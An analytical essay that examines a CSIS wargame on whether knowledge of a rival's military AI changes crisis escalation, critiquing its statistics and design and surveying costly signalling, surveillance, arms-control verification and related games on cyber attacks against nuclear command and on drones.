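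A player who saw a 95% chance of a conventional reply and a 5% chance of a nuclear one could not record both. In round 3, both groups chose conventional strikes on their nuclear forces as the main risk, and Purple had just carried out such strikes. If most players gave the obvious answer, the scale could not show much difference in how frightened they were.

In the round 3 discussion, the known group expressed more concern about a limited nuclear strike, a difference that the scores did not capture. This group also used less force.

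### Why the unknown group hit harder

By round 3 all players agreed that Green and Purple were at war and that Purple was hostile. The known group nevertheless chose limited strikes, and talked about signaling to both Purple's leaders and its algorithms that there was still a way out. The unknown group chose stronger strikes that stayed below the nuclear threshold. They called this "escalating to de-escalate", a phrase Western analysts usually apply to Russian nuclear doctrine, and argued that heavy strikes were the best way to prevent greater hostilities.

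CSIS thinks these players used force to make up for missing intelligence on their rival. If so, not knowing about Purple's AI made them more forceful, contrary to the theory that people wait when facing the unknown. CSIS also warns that testing a rival's capabilities to reduce uncertainty could cause inadvertent escalation.

The players' reasoning about targets suggests a less dramatic explanation. Destroying a rival's weapons usually takes more force than confusing its software, so a group that attacks the weapons because it cannot find the software may strike harder without wanting to raise the stakes. Alternatively, knowing about Purple's AI may have made players more cautious, as the known group's worry about nuclear use suggests. No group faced a rival without AI, so nobody can say which of the two groups departed from normal behaviour.

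In round 2, the fighting had begun and Purple had killed four of Green's advisers. The players chose military responses in that round too, but CSIS reports only their targets and perceived risks, not whether the unknown group chose stronger responses. That comparison is needed to test the report's headline claim that intelligence gaps make escalation more likely "only once" states are fighting each other. If the groups responded equally strongly in round 2, the start of fighting cannot be what made the difference.

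To show that the effect of ignorance grew, the organisers would also need to test whether the gap between the groups was larger in round 3 than in round 1. A significant difference in round 3 and an insignificant one in round 1 do not show this, because the effect could have been the same size in both rounds but met the 5% significance threshold in only one. The comparison would be difficult because players could choose diplomatic, economic or military options in round 1, but only military options in round 3.

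### How much 29 players can show

CSIS did more than most wargamers by including a comparison group and running statistical tests. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, written by a team of wargamers for War on the Rocks, reports that most of the self-described analytic games it reviewed did not adequately quantify statistical significance, account for errors and biases, or run enough control baselines. Small runs with uncontrolled variables are the norm, largely because players' time is expensive. The calculations below use CSIS's published numbers but were not made by CSIS.

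The published counts do not quite match the number of players. If 29 people each made three choices in round 1, there should be 87 choices. But the report gives 14 choices as 36% of one side's total and 23 as 60% of the other's, which implies about 39 and 38 choices, or 77 in all. Thirteen players on each side would make 78 choices, so perhaps three people's answers are missing and one person left a blank. CSIS does not explain the gap in its main text. It probably matters little, but three people are about a tenth of the sample.

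The difference between 14 out of 39 and 23 out of 38 is probably weaker evidence than a standard test implies. The test gives a p-value of about 0.03, meaning a gap at least this large would occur about 3% of the time if the briefing made no difference. But the test assumes that the 77 choices were independent, and about 26 people made three each. A cautious player is likely to be cautious all three times, so the second and third choices probably add less information than the first.

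Statisticians adjust for this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of choices per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's choices. With three choices and a correlation of 0.5, the variance doubles and the p-value rises to about 0.13. The true difference could then be anything from 6 percentage points fewer level-3 choices in the unknown group to 55 points more. A correlation of 0.11 would be enough to raise the p-value above 0.05. But if players deliberately balanced a forceful step with a mild one, the correlation would be negative and the evidence would be stronger than the simple test suggests. CSIS could calculate the correlation from its raw data.

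Testing level 3 at all is also a problem, because its gap stands out for its size. The scale has six levels, and testing only the most striking of six gaps produces "significant" results too often. A test that groups the choices as level 1, level 3 or anything else gives a p-value of about 0.07, even before adjusting for players choosing three times. The difference in mildest choices, 10 against 4, gives about 0.09 by itself. Both patterns are worth following up, but neither establishes that players who know less about a rival's AI probe more.

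#### What the missing differences mean

With 13 to 15 players in each group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is about one standard deviation or larger. The standard deviation measures how far players typically are from their group's average. If that distance is one level of forcefulness, the briefing would have to shift the group's average by about one level for the experiment to detect the effect reliably.

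An effect half that size would still matter to a government, but this experiment would detect it only about a quarter of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 64 players a side, more than four times as many as CSIS had. CSIS reports that AI knowledge had no observable effect on strategy. That result makes a huge effect on early crisis choices unlikely, but it is compatible with a moderate one in either direction.

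Low power also inflates the effects that reach significance. With 14 players a side, the measured gap has to be at least about 0.8 standard deviations to be significant at the 5% level. If the true effect is half a standard deviation, every experiment of this size that detects it will exaggerate it by more than half. The gap measured in round 3 is therefore probably too large, even if the effect is real.

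#### One positive result out of six

The report gives results for six tests: the mix of instruments, average forcefulness, targeting, perceived risk in round 2, perceived risk in round 3, and the strength of the final response. If ignorance had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. The true figure is probably somewhat lower because the tests share players and so are not independent. Under a common correction, a result would be significant only if its p-value were below 0.0083 (0.05 divided by six). The text of the CSIS report does not give the p-value for round 3.

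Suppose instead that ignorance had a moderate effect, half a standard deviation, on all six measures. Each test would have about a 25% chance of detecting it, and the chance of exactly one significant result would be about 36%, compared with about 23% if ignorance had no effect. So the results are only about one and a half times as likely if ignorance has such an effect as if it has none.

The results would be stronger evidence if someone had predicted beforehand that only the final use of force would differ. Again assuming a moderate effect, that exact pattern is about five times as likely if the prediction is true as it is if ignorance has no effect. But the report's text contains no such prediction. The experiment was designed to test whether knowledge of a rival's AI affects crisis behaviour generally, and the idea that it matters only after fighting starts was developed afterwards to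 explain the results.

In a game this small, a single player can also decide whether a result is statistically significant. Suppose that 14 players in each room had to choose between a limited strike and a heavy one, and that 4 in the known group and 10 in the unknown group chose the heavy strike. Fisher's exact test, which statisticians often use for small samples, gives a p-value of 0.057, which is not significant. If one more person in the unknown group had chosen the heavy strike, the p-value would be 0.02, which is significant. These numbers are invented, since the players had a wider range of options.

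#### Two rooms and who was in them

The players also talked to one another, and CSIS refers to "group decisionmaking" in the unknown group. If just one player in that group, such as an articulate retired general, thought of "escalating to de-escalate" and persuaded the others, the round 3 result may reflect that player's persuasiveness and have nothing to do with AI.

The formula for repeated choices also applies to rooms, with m as the number of people in each. If the choices of players in the same room have a correlation of 0.1, then 29 players in two rooms provide about as much information as 12 people deciding alone. If each of the two exercises had one room per treatment, the 29 players were in four rooms and provide about as much information as 18 people deciding alone. The figure of 12 understates the problem with two rooms, because each room would have a different briefing, facilitator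 and conversation, and no statistical test could show which of these caused the difference between the rooms.

CSIS acknowledges that age, gender and type of national security experience could have affected the results. Soldiers and diplomats, for example, may well disagree about how hard to retaliate after an enemy has bombed their airfields. If 28 players were split evenly between military officers and civilians, random assignment would put at least nine of the 14 officers in the same room about a quarter of the time. If CSIS published the composition of each room, others could check for such an imbalance.

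### Did "known" also mean "equal"?

The design may have a flaw that a larger experiment would not fix. The CSIS report says that the game varied whether Purple's AI was known or unknown, but its discussion of target choice describes Purple's capabilities in the known treatment as "known and balanced". The report does not quote the two intelligence estimates, so it is unclear what the known group learned. If these players learned that Purple's AI was about as good as their own, the briefing both informed them about the rival's AI and reassured them that they were not behind.

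Any difference between the groups could come from uncertainty itself or from what players believed about the balance of AI capability. Players in the unknown group may have feared that Purple was ahead and used more force to compensate, or assumed that Purple was behind and pressed their advantage. In both cases they would have been reacting to an imbalance they imagined, not to uncertainty itself. The known group may have held back because an equal rival could retaliate at machine speed, which was one of their stated concerns.

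The distinction matters because equally ignorant players can behave in opposite ways, as the two Arvian cabinets do in the worked example. For either cabinet, the "effect of ignorance" would also depend on whether the organisers compared it with a cabinet that knows Belmar's AI is weak or one that knows it is strong.

CSIS suggests that future games should add treatments with different levels of AI, such as "no AI/ML capability" and "more AI/ML capability". Isolating the effect of ignorance would require at least four groups. Three would learn that the rival's AI was worse than theirs, equal or better, and the fourth would learn nothing but would estimate how likely each of these was. The organisers could then average the behaviour of the three informed groups, weighted by the uninformed group's estimates. If the uninformed group used more force than this average, its ignorance would be increasing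 the use of force beyond any effect of optimism or pessimism about the rival's AI.

### Claims about AI in general

CSIS also takes the two groups' similar behavior in round 1 as evidence that AI is not inherently escalatory, arguing that the groups would otherwise have behaved differently. This does not follow, because both groups faced a rival with military AI. If AI made every crisis more dangerous by the same amount, it would have affected both groups equally, and the comparison would not have revealed the effect.

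CSIS's argument about the security dilemma has a similar problem. CSIS says that if unfamiliar AI had triggered such a dilemma, players would have chosen more severe steps, and in round 1 they did not. The players did look for diplomatic ways out, and they sent more surveillance while worrying about how Purple would read it. But Purple's response to these steps was scripted in advance, so at most the game shows that these players did not rush to use force at the start.

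CSIS goes further still in its policy recommendations, urging the national security community to "stop worrying about Skynet", the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, and to build more software that helps officials handle information. Such software may be useful, but the 29 players did not use an AI adviser in the game the report describes, so their behaviour provides no evidence about how officials would behave with one. The results better support the recommendation that intelligence agencies find out where rivals have integrated AI, and that before a crisis nuclear powers discuss rules on attacking each other's processing and decision-making systems.

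The authors are more cautious in their conclusion, where they say that their observations are limited, that experts are often wrong and may fail to see change coming, and that future games should include more people from outside the United States and members of the general public. They also describe AI as about as likely to stabilise a crisis as to destabilise it. The experiment does not support a claim that precise, but it seems to leave both possibilities open.

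### Repeating the experiment

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the experiment by October 2026, more than three years after CSIS ran it. In 2025 Rautenbach was still urging researchers to study AI and nuclear risk using experimental wargames with controlled variables. The Hoover Institution held a public panel in October 2025 on how AI might calm or inflame a US-China crisis, but a panel does not test whether the round 3 result holds up.

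Finding enough players would be difficult but possible. For *The Coming Storm*, a study of escalation in Ukraine, CSIS brought together over 60 people with at least ten years' experience for three simulations in March 2022. Recruiting twice that number would provide about the 128 players, 64 per group, needed to detect a half-standard-deviation effect in a two-group game. The four-group design would need about 256. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer recruited 580 for the game about cyber weapons and nuclear forces in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*.

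Language models would be much cheaper than human players. Kenneth Payne of King's College London, who set models against one another in simulated nuclear crises for *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), argues that they can play thousands of games and so generate data that would be prohibitively expensive to collect from people. Researchers could rerun the CSIS crisis this way, changing only the paragraph about Purple's AI. But Panda and Reddie (2026) point out in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* that games between language models provide data on the models, not on the human behaviour behind wars, and Payne himself presents his results as a study of machine psychology. Rerunning the crisis with models, however many times, would therefore not replicate the choices of the 29 officials.

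Models may still help organisers find weaknesses in a design before they spend money on human players. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of Payne's games. In the games described in War on the Rocks, model players instead avoided war in a border dispute, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the organisers gave that side an explicit aim of settling the dispute on its own terms. The wargamers ran each version only a few times, and their game differed from Payne's in other ways too, so they do not claim to know what caused the difference.

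Human players' choices may also depend on the aims they are given. CSIS told both groups to limit the risk of a wider war, which may have kept their early choices similar whatever they knew about Purple's AI. A replication could give half of each group that instruction and tell the other half to defend Orange whatever the risk. If ignorance of Purple's AI led to more force under both instructions, the round 3 result would be much harder to dismiss as an accident of one game.

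## Surveillance and peaceful signals as answers to the gap

In the first round of the CSIS game, before Purple had fired anything, both groups of players wanted more surveillance and more diplomacy. The known group could not agree on whether Purple was hostile. Its members thought Purple was objecting to Green's activity in the region, and they wanted diplomats to carry clear messages to Purple's leaders. Some favoured a public call for de-escalation, while others preferred to warn Purple's elites privately, through third parties or influence campaigns. Most wanted to send more surveillance to get early warning of Purple's deployments and to share the results privately with allies.

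CSIS reports more diplomatic outreach in the unknown group, whose members hoped to reduce their uncertainty about Purple's AI by talking. They believed the crisis would be more stable if each side understood the other's AI. They also proposed third-party mediation and moving ships and aircraft away from Purple, and they were willing to slow operations to give diplomats time. This difference between the groups comes from the organisers' account of the discussions, and the steps players chose do not clearly support it.

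The unknown group wanted surveillance partly to find out whether Purple was using AI-assisted surveillance that might misread Green's intentions. The plan is somewhat circular, because if Purple had such a system, the aircraft Green sent to look for it would be among the first things the system might misread.

### What a patrol flight can reveal

American U-2s photographed missiles in Cuba in 1962, but aerial photographs can't show what a rival's AI is able to do. Arvia's cabinet would have to infer from the behavior of Belmar's forces whether Belmar's software can raise an alert by itself.

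As the patrol aircraft nears the coast, Belmar's radars track it, and the crew can record the radars' locations and frequencies. Arvia thus learns about the sensors that supply the software. The crew can also time how long Belmar's missile batteries take to go on alert after the first radar contact. Arvia can vary the height and direction of later flights and see which batteries respond. If they respond the same way every time, Belmar is probably following a fixed rule, although the rule could be in a program or an officer's handbook.

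Response times are less informative in a crisis than in peacetime. Suppose Arvia thinks it equally likely that software or an officer controls the alert, and that batteries under software control respond within two minutes 90% of the time. In peacetime, batteries that wait for an officer might respond that fast only 10% of the time, so a fast response would raise Arvia's estimate of software control to 90%. In a crisis, officers are already at their desks and might respond that fast 60% of the time, so a fast response would raise the estimate only to 60%. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that Arvia should have flown its patrols months earlier.

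No flight can show what data Belmar trained its model on, whether officers feel free to overrule it, or what ministers do with its estimates. Belmar can also keep its batteries still during a patrol to hide how they work. Even if Arvia correctly infers how the system reacts to a lone aircraft, it may react differently to fifty, or after an update.

### How the rival may read the flight

The known group worried that Purple's AI-assisted warning system might not be able to distinguish a show of resolve from deliberate escalation, and thought that direct contact with Purple's leaders would reduce this danger. They also expected the software to estimate probabilities rather than immediately conclude that war was imminent. Because surveillance flights are common and wars are rare, a system trained on past data should treat a few more flights as routine. CSIS agrees and adds that a human will almost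 certainly be involved in the decision.

The rarity of war is less reassuring during a crisis. Suppose the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a thousand, and a surge of patrol flights is 20 times as likely before an attack as at other times. A system that detects the surge should raise its estimate of the chance of attack to about 2%. But if the political crisis has already raised the starting estimate to 5%, the same surge raises it to about 51%. Commanders who fear losing their missiles on the ground won't wait for the estimate to reach 51%. If they raise the alert at 10%, the surge is enough to trigger it from a starting estimate of just over half a percent.

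The players' argument works better if the software has no information about the crisis and starts from the peacetime rate. It would then be slow to raise a false alarm, but also slow to detect a real attack. Purple's engineers would presumably try to correct the slow detection, and Green cannot tell whether they have.

Surveillance can also cause escalation even when nobody misreads it. Players in the unknown group expected that if Purple detected more collection and early-warning assets, its leaders would feel pressure to deploy forces to avoid appearing to have fallen behind. Purple's leaders might also object to aircraft they knew were unarmed, because the information the aircraft collected would help Green choose targets if war broke out.

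The players decided surveillance was worth the risk because they needed to follow Purple's actions as they happened. This is a good reason to watch Purple's ships and missiles, but a weaker reason to expect surveillance to resolve the players' uncertainty about Purple's AI.

### When officials must approve each flight

CSIS players could choose surveillance from a menu without deciding where each aircraft would fly. An earlier set of exercises, "On the Radar," required that decision. *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, from CSIS's Project on Nuclear Issues, describes these exercises, in which nearly 150 people played eight crisis games during 2019. A technology team, playing the US agencies that collect intelligence, proposed ways to learn more about the adversary. A policy team, playing senior officials who advise the president, voted on each proposal and could attach conditions.

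Five of the games were about a crisis with China over the Taiwan Strait, in which US satellites had stopped sending images and US ships had lost reliable satellite navigation. The other three were about North Korea, which had attacked a South Korean island, taken 50 marines hostage and seized a ridge 20 kilometres inside South Korea.

| Proposed tool | Approved, China | Approved, North Korea |
|---|---|---|
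| Small satellites | 6 of 8 | 6 of 6 |
| Drones in the air | 15 of 25 | 16 of 25 |
| Undersea drones | 9 of 15 | 1 of 3 |
| Cyber intrusion through an unknown software flaw | 4 of 7 | 3 of 3 |
| Small sensors placed on land | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| AI software to analyse what the US collected | 5 of 6 | 3 of 3 |

The published figures for North Korea are not fully consistent. For example, according to the report's text, policy teams approved fixed nets of undersea drones three times out of four, but the total in its voting table is lower. The scenarios differed in both how far the fighting had gone and how strong the adversary was, so the votes can't be used to tell which of these mattered.

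The technology teams were surprised by how cautious the policy teams were and considered some of their decisions irrational. Policy teams usually kept collectors out of the adversary's territory, even in the North Korean crisis, where fighting had already started. They often preferred visible aircraft to stealthy ones because an adversary that discovered a hidden aircraft might assume the worst. They considered aircraft riskier than undersea drones, partly because a public shoot-down could force the president to respond. One group wanted to send crewed aircraft into the disputed area before any drones. The organisers suspected that Iran's recent shoot-down of a US Global Hawk drone, in June 2019, had influenced this decision.

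Policy teams were especially wary of anything aimed at an adversary's command systems. They couldn't find a way to separate nuclear from conventional command, even for missions that only collected information. They tended to reject such missions even when they were seriously hampered by not knowing how the adversary made decisions. But Arvia would have to look at command systems to learn whether software or an officer raises the alert. The teams were more willing to approve satellites, which would show very little about this.

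Some participants were bolder against North Korea, and one said it would be "deeply irresponsible" not to learn as much as possible about the country's nuclear capabilities, although the votes on this were far from unanimous. The organisers did not design the games to produce replicable data, and the participants were not trying to find out about an adversary's AI. Still, the votes suggest that officials who support "more surveillance" in general may reject the missions that would reveal the most about a rival's AI.

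### Cheap talk and costly signals

Green could also tell Purple that it does not intend to attack. Political scientists call this cheap talk. One of them, Keren Yarhi-Milo, summarises the standard view that either a benign or a malign government could take an action that requires no sacrifice, so the action provides no credible information about which kind of government it is.

A costly signal can be credible if a hostile government would be less willing than a peaceful one to send it, but a hostile government may gain more from being believed peaceful. Suppose that being believed is worth 0.1 to a peaceful Arvia, which avoids a war, and 0.2 to an Arvia that plans a surprise attack and wants Belmar to relax. Both would make a gesture that lowers their payoff by 0.05 whatever happens next, so Belmar would learn nothing from it. If the gesture lowers their payoff by 0.15, only the attacker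 would make it. No fixed loss would deter the attacker but not the peaceful Arvia. But a penalty of 0.25 that applies only if Arvia attacks would make deception unprofitable for the attacker and take nothing from the peaceful Arvia.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, reach a similar conclusion about a much larger problem. They ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, and they assess four kinds of cost:

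- **Sunk costs** are paid immediately, whatever the government does later. An aggressive state would also pay them to buy time.
- **Instalment costs** are paid later, again whatever the government does, and have the same weakness.
- **Tied hands** mean a penalty for breaking a promise, usually to the government's reputation. The penalty is aimed at the right behaviour, but it may be too small, since voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an enemy.
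- **Reducible costs** are paid immediately but recovered through good behaviour, as when a state puts assets in escrow and loses them if it attacks. Patell and Guest consider these among the more promising signals, though there is little precedent for them.

They doubt that any of these would reassure a rival that was sure the United States would gain overwhelming power and use it. But a rival with realistic doubts about this might need only a little reassurance to decide against a preventive attack. The same may be true in the crisis over the strait, where Arvia has far less to gain from deceiving Belmar and a moderate penalty could outweigh that gain.

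Even so, reassurance is generally harder than showing resolve, according to *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026). One reason is that a country whose power is growing may cooperate now because it is weak and stop once it is strong. If Belmar expects Arvia's AI to improve quickly, Arvia's good behaviour this month is weak evidence of how it will behave next year. A second reason is that peaceful gestures often leave the sender more vulnerable, so even a peaceful government may not make them. Belmar therefore shouldn't conclude that Arvia is hostile just because it keeps its ships where they are.

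Rivals may also fail to respond to signals as theory predicts. *Are Costly Signals More Credible* (Quek 2016) reports three experiments on sunk costs. Participants randomly assigned strong resolve were more likely to pay the costs, but receivers did not back down as senders had expected them to. Quek's later study, *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, found that all four kinds of cost could improve credibility when high, but only reducible costs could when low. These results make escrow look more attractive, although people in an experiment have much less to lose than a cabinet that wrongly trusts its enemy.

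### Would a machine notice?

Purple's warning software, as well as its leaders, may now interpret a peaceful signal. RAND's wargame report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) concludes that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially signals of de-escalation. The table applies this concern to the gestures the CSIS players discussed, assuming that Purple's software uses radar, satellite and radio data.

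| Gesture | Cost to Green | Can Green reverse it? | Would leaders notice? | Would the software notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private message | Almost none | At once | Yes, but they may not believe it | No |
| Public call for calm | Embarrassment if Green then attacks | At once, at that price | Yes | No, unless it also monitors the news |
| Third-party mediation | Delay and less control over the terms | Yes, but the mediator would know who walked out | Yes | No |
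| Moving ships and aircraft away | Slower help for Orange | Aircraft in hours, ships in days | Yes | Yes, but it could misclassify the movement |
| Slowing operations | Lost time and initiative | Within hours | Perhaps not | Perhaps, as reduced activity |
| Explaining its own AI | Exposed weaknesses | Green can't take the information back, but can change the system | Yes, but they may be unable to check it | No |

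Moving forces away is probably the most informative gesture the players proposed. If Green sends its ships two days' sailing from Purple, it gives up the chance to attack tomorrow. This mainly hurts Green if it is lying about its intentions, because a peaceful Green loses little unless Purple attacks. Withdrawing aircraft is less convincing because they can return the same evening. Yoder's point about exposure applies to both ships and aircraft, since Orange is less safe while Green's forces are away, and Purple might treat the withdrawal as an opportunity.

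The software may also classify a peaceful withdrawal as a warning sign, because a government preparing to strike has good reason to move aircraft out of reach of retaliation. Purple's leaders could correct this error if Green had told them privately about the movement beforehand and they trusted the explanation more than the alarm. Green's message would then be useful even though a false one would have been just as easy to send, because Purple could compare it with what Green's ships did next.

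Mediation can similarly make a promise slightly more credible. If Green promises not to strike, and the promise is made to a mediator whom both governments need for other reasons, Green has something to lose by breaking it. But none of this reaches the software unless someone in Purple enters it, and officials busy responding to an alarm may not.

Governments can prepare more specific signals about AI before a crisis. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists several. A government could publicly commit to testing its models, spend money on testing facilities, regularly account for the AI chips in its data centres, or invest in models whose reasoning people can inspect. These projects take months or years, so Arvia could not complete them tonight. Some are also much better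 evidence of responsible engineering than of peaceful intent, since a government planning a war would want reliable AI too.

### Proving restraint can expose the system

The unknown group hoped that mutual clarity about AI would stabilise the crisis, but a government that provides it may make itself easier to attack. Suppose Belmar wants to prove that an officer, not the software, decides when to alert the missile batteries. It could show Arvia's inspectors how warning data travels from the radars to the officer and on to the batteries. This would reassure the inspectors, but it would also show them which link to jam.

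*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains why this problem is worse for some technologies than for others. Arms control must reveal enough to detect cheating without exposing a state's other secrets. Inspectors need more access when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, and their inspections reveal more unrelated secrets when the technology is spread throughout the economy and the armed forces. Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 military technologies on these two dimensions and found that states had almost never agreed to limit those with both problems, such as drones and cyber weapons. They call this combination a dead zone for arms control.

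Nuclear technology has only the first problem. A reactor can serve peaceful or military purposes, but inspecting one reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft, so governments have accepted intrusive inspections. In their essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone because checking how a country uses it could reveal algorithms, training data and deployment patterns. Hickey (2024) argues in *The GPT Dilemma* that the general-purpose models behind chatbots lower the cost of turning civilian AI to military use, which makes another state's intentions even harder to judge from what it builds.

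An inspector's findings may also go out of date quickly. Patell and Guest point out that anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo the training that makes the model refuse certain requests. A rival would also have to believe that there are no dangerous systems it hasn't seen.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies could instead make military AI easier to recognise, for example by running it on separate networks with distinctive hardware. This would reveal less than opening up the models, but it might also help an enemy work out which buildings to bomb. Karl Mueller describes a version of this conflict in the same collection, arguing that a state can't maximise both the protection that deters an attack and the vulnerability that reassures a rival.

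A narrower disclosure may be more practical. Belmar could say only that an officer must approve every alert, without revealing the model or the network. Surveillance would then be more useful, because Arvia could use its patrols to test a specific claim. If the batteries went on alert four seconds after radar contact, the claim would almost certainly be false. If they took three minutes, it would be more believable, although Belmar could have programmed a delay.

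### Purple was always going to attack

The CSIS game cannot show whether any of these measures would work, because Purple followed a script and no player on its side had to decide whether a patrol flight looked like preparation for war. The "On the Radar" exercises have a similar limitation, because both teams played for the United States.

The script may have affected the game's main result. The unknown group seems to have put more hope in diplomacy, and Purple responded with missiles. When the group later chose heavier strikes, some members may have been reacting to the apparent failure of their restraint rather than to their ignorance of Purple's AI. CSIS's account of round 3 doesn't mention this motive, but the organisers could test for it by having Purple sometimes accept mediation.

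CSET recommends including costly signals in tabletop exercises with both allies and competitors. In a useful version, a live team would play Purple, using software that displays an estimated chance of attack. The organisers could randomly vary whether Green sends patrols, withdraws its ships or does neither, and whether a diplomatic message arrives first. This would let the organisers see whether Purple's players raise their alert level, and whether they follow the message or the software when the two conflict.

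## Other experiments on new technology and escalation

The CSIS game had only 29 players, and no larger published game appears to have varied what players know about a rival's AI. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), for example, had 107 national security experts play a fictional US-China crisis, but mainly to compare them with language models. Researchers have also run games about other new military technologies, such as cyber weapons, drones and autonomous warships. How relevant these games are depends on what the players were uncertain about, since not knowing how long your own weapon will work is a different problem from not knowing how good your rival's is.

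### A way into nuclear command

Schneider and colleagues ran the largest of these games, with 580 players in 115 teams. Most players were American, and 56% had at least 15 years of professional experience, though students and Silicon Valley technologists also took part. Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of "Our State" in a dispute with an equally strong nuclear neighbour, "Other State".

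In the first crisis, Other State stirs up a revolt in a border region, claims the region and threatens to defend it with nuclear weapons. In the second, it invades and mobilises its nuclear forces, and players learn that it is considering using them first. Each team wrote one plan per crisis, and nobody played Other State.

The teams differed only in what they knew about two possible cyber attacks on nuclear command, control and communications, the sensors, links and procedures through which leaders order a launch. Some teams had an exploit, a secret way to break into Other State's system and stop it from launching nuclear weapons. Some had a vulnerability, where Other State had the same kind of access to their system. The researchers randomly assigned each team an exploit, a vulnerability, both or neither.

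Schneider and colleagues described the two attacks in almost identical terms. Each was very likely to succeed and would last for an unknown time. Teams with the exploit did not know how long they would keep their access, and teams with the vulnerability did not know how to fix it. Schneider and colleagues accept that such a powerful attack is unlikely unless a state has built a highly centralised system with very little back-up. They chose the worst case so that, if even this did not change how players behaved, they could rule out an effect from weaker attacks too.

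The game tested three predictions. If uncertainty frightens leaders into acting first, the vulnerable teams should have been the most likely to use nuclear weapons, and if it makes leaders cautious, they should have been the least likely. If the danger comes from misplaced certainty instead, the exploit should have mattered more than the vulnerability, and teams with the exploit should have attacked more.

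The researchers asked each team to describe its plan and choose from a list of 16 actions, then surveyed the players individually. They looked at whether teams used nuclear weapons or put them on alert, gave lower commanders the authority to launch, automated the launch, or planned counterforce attacks, which aim to destroy or disable the enemy's nuclear weapons.

| Team had | Nuclear alert, first crisis | Cyber attack on nuclear command, second crisis | Nuclear weapons used, second crisis |
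|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | Over 30% across both groups without the exploit | None |
| Neither | 28% | Over 30% across both groups without the exploit | None |

### Confidence mattered more than fear

No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis. In the second, 9% of teams did, about ten at most, and all of them had the exploit. If the exploit made no difference, the chance that all of these teams would come from the groups that had it would be less than 0.5%.

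The smaller differences are less certain. In the first crisis, about 40% of the teams with the exploit put their nuclear forces on alert, compared with 28% of those without it. With roughly 29 teams in each group, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in five. Nuclear use was also lower when a vulnerability was added, at 11% rather than 21%, but there are too few cases to rule out chance.

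The exploit also encouraged other kinds of attack. In the second crisis, 43 teams described counterforce campaigns in their written plans. Twenty discussed a cyber attack on Other State's nuclear command, and another 19 combined one with other attacks, such as air strikes or special forces raids. The other four planned counterforce attacks without a cyber attack.

Schneider and colleagues attribute much of this to overconfidence. Overconfidence is hard to establish for the teams with the exploit, because their briefing gave the attack a high chance of success and they had no reason to doubt it. The teams without the exploit provide better evidence. Their briefing ruled out access to Other State's nuclear command, yet over 30% of them included a cyber attack on it in their second plan, often as the centrepiece. Some vulnerable teams also planned to patch a hole in their own system even though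 they had no way to find it.

Those with the exploit also had a reason to hurry, even if they weren't overconfident, because a secret way into a network may close at any time. Schneider and colleagues connect this to what the political scientists Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay call the cyber commitment problem, in which a state acts early to use an advantage it expects to lose.

A simple calculation shows why confidence should matter so much. Suppose a successful attack on a rival's nuclear forces is worth 1 to the attacker, a failed one is worth -9 because the rival retaliates, and waiting is worth 0. Attacking is then worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 90%, so a cabinet that puts the chance at 70% holds back but would attack if it convinced itself the chance was 95%. If the cabinet instead expects waiting to be worth -4 on average, because the rival may strike first, attacking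 is worthwhile at anything above 50%. So doubt about whether an attack will work restrains leaders most when waiting looks fairly safe.

Many players thought the exploit was less escalatory than air strikes or an invasion because it was covert. Other State might well have disagreed, since a government that suddenly loses control of its nuclear weapons has good reason to think a disarming attack has begun. Nobody played Other State, so the game could not show how it would have reacted.

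### Why the vulnerable teams held back

Fear of a cyber attack did not cause the panic that many scholars had expected. No team with only a vulnerability used nuclear weapons, and these teams were the least likely to put their forces on nuclear alert in the second crisis. In the surveys, 60% of their players in the first crisis and 48% in the second said the vulnerability had made them more restrained with nuclear weapons. No team cited fear of the vulnerability in its written plan as a reason for using nuclear weapons.

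The evidence that the vulnerability caused this restraint is weaker than it looks. Teams with neither an exploit nor a vulnerability also never used nuclear weapons, and in the first crisis both groups went on alert at the same rate. The case therefore rests largely on the players' own explanations, and some of those describe being unable to fire rather than choosing not to. One player said "we didn't think we'd be able to", because of the enemy's exploit.

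No team in this group used nuclear weapons, but that doesn't prove the risk is negligible either. If about 25 of these teams played the second crisis and each had an 11% chance of using nuclear weapons, there would still be about a one-in-twenty chance that none did.

At first, having a vulnerability made some teams more careful with their own cyber weapons. In the first crisis, 45% of the exploit-only teams used the exploit, about twice the rate among teams that also had a vulnerability. This caution had disappeared by the second crisis, when some teams with both felt they had to use the exploit because they were vulnerable.

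Some vulnerable teams tried to protect their ability to retaliate by giving up control over it. One planned to let lower commanders launch nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack or a successful cyber attack on the command system, and to tell Other State so. Others proposed automatic retaliation. Such measures may deter a deliberate attack, but they make it easier for a false alarm or a software fault to start a nuclear war. A leader who fears a rival's AI might make the same choice, and researchers who only counted the missiles fired during a game would miss this danger.

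### Losing a drone or losing a crew

In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested whether leaders retaliate less when the enemy destroys a machine than when it kills people. He had two incidents from 2015 in mind. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October, and Russia did not visibly retaliate. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet the following month, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

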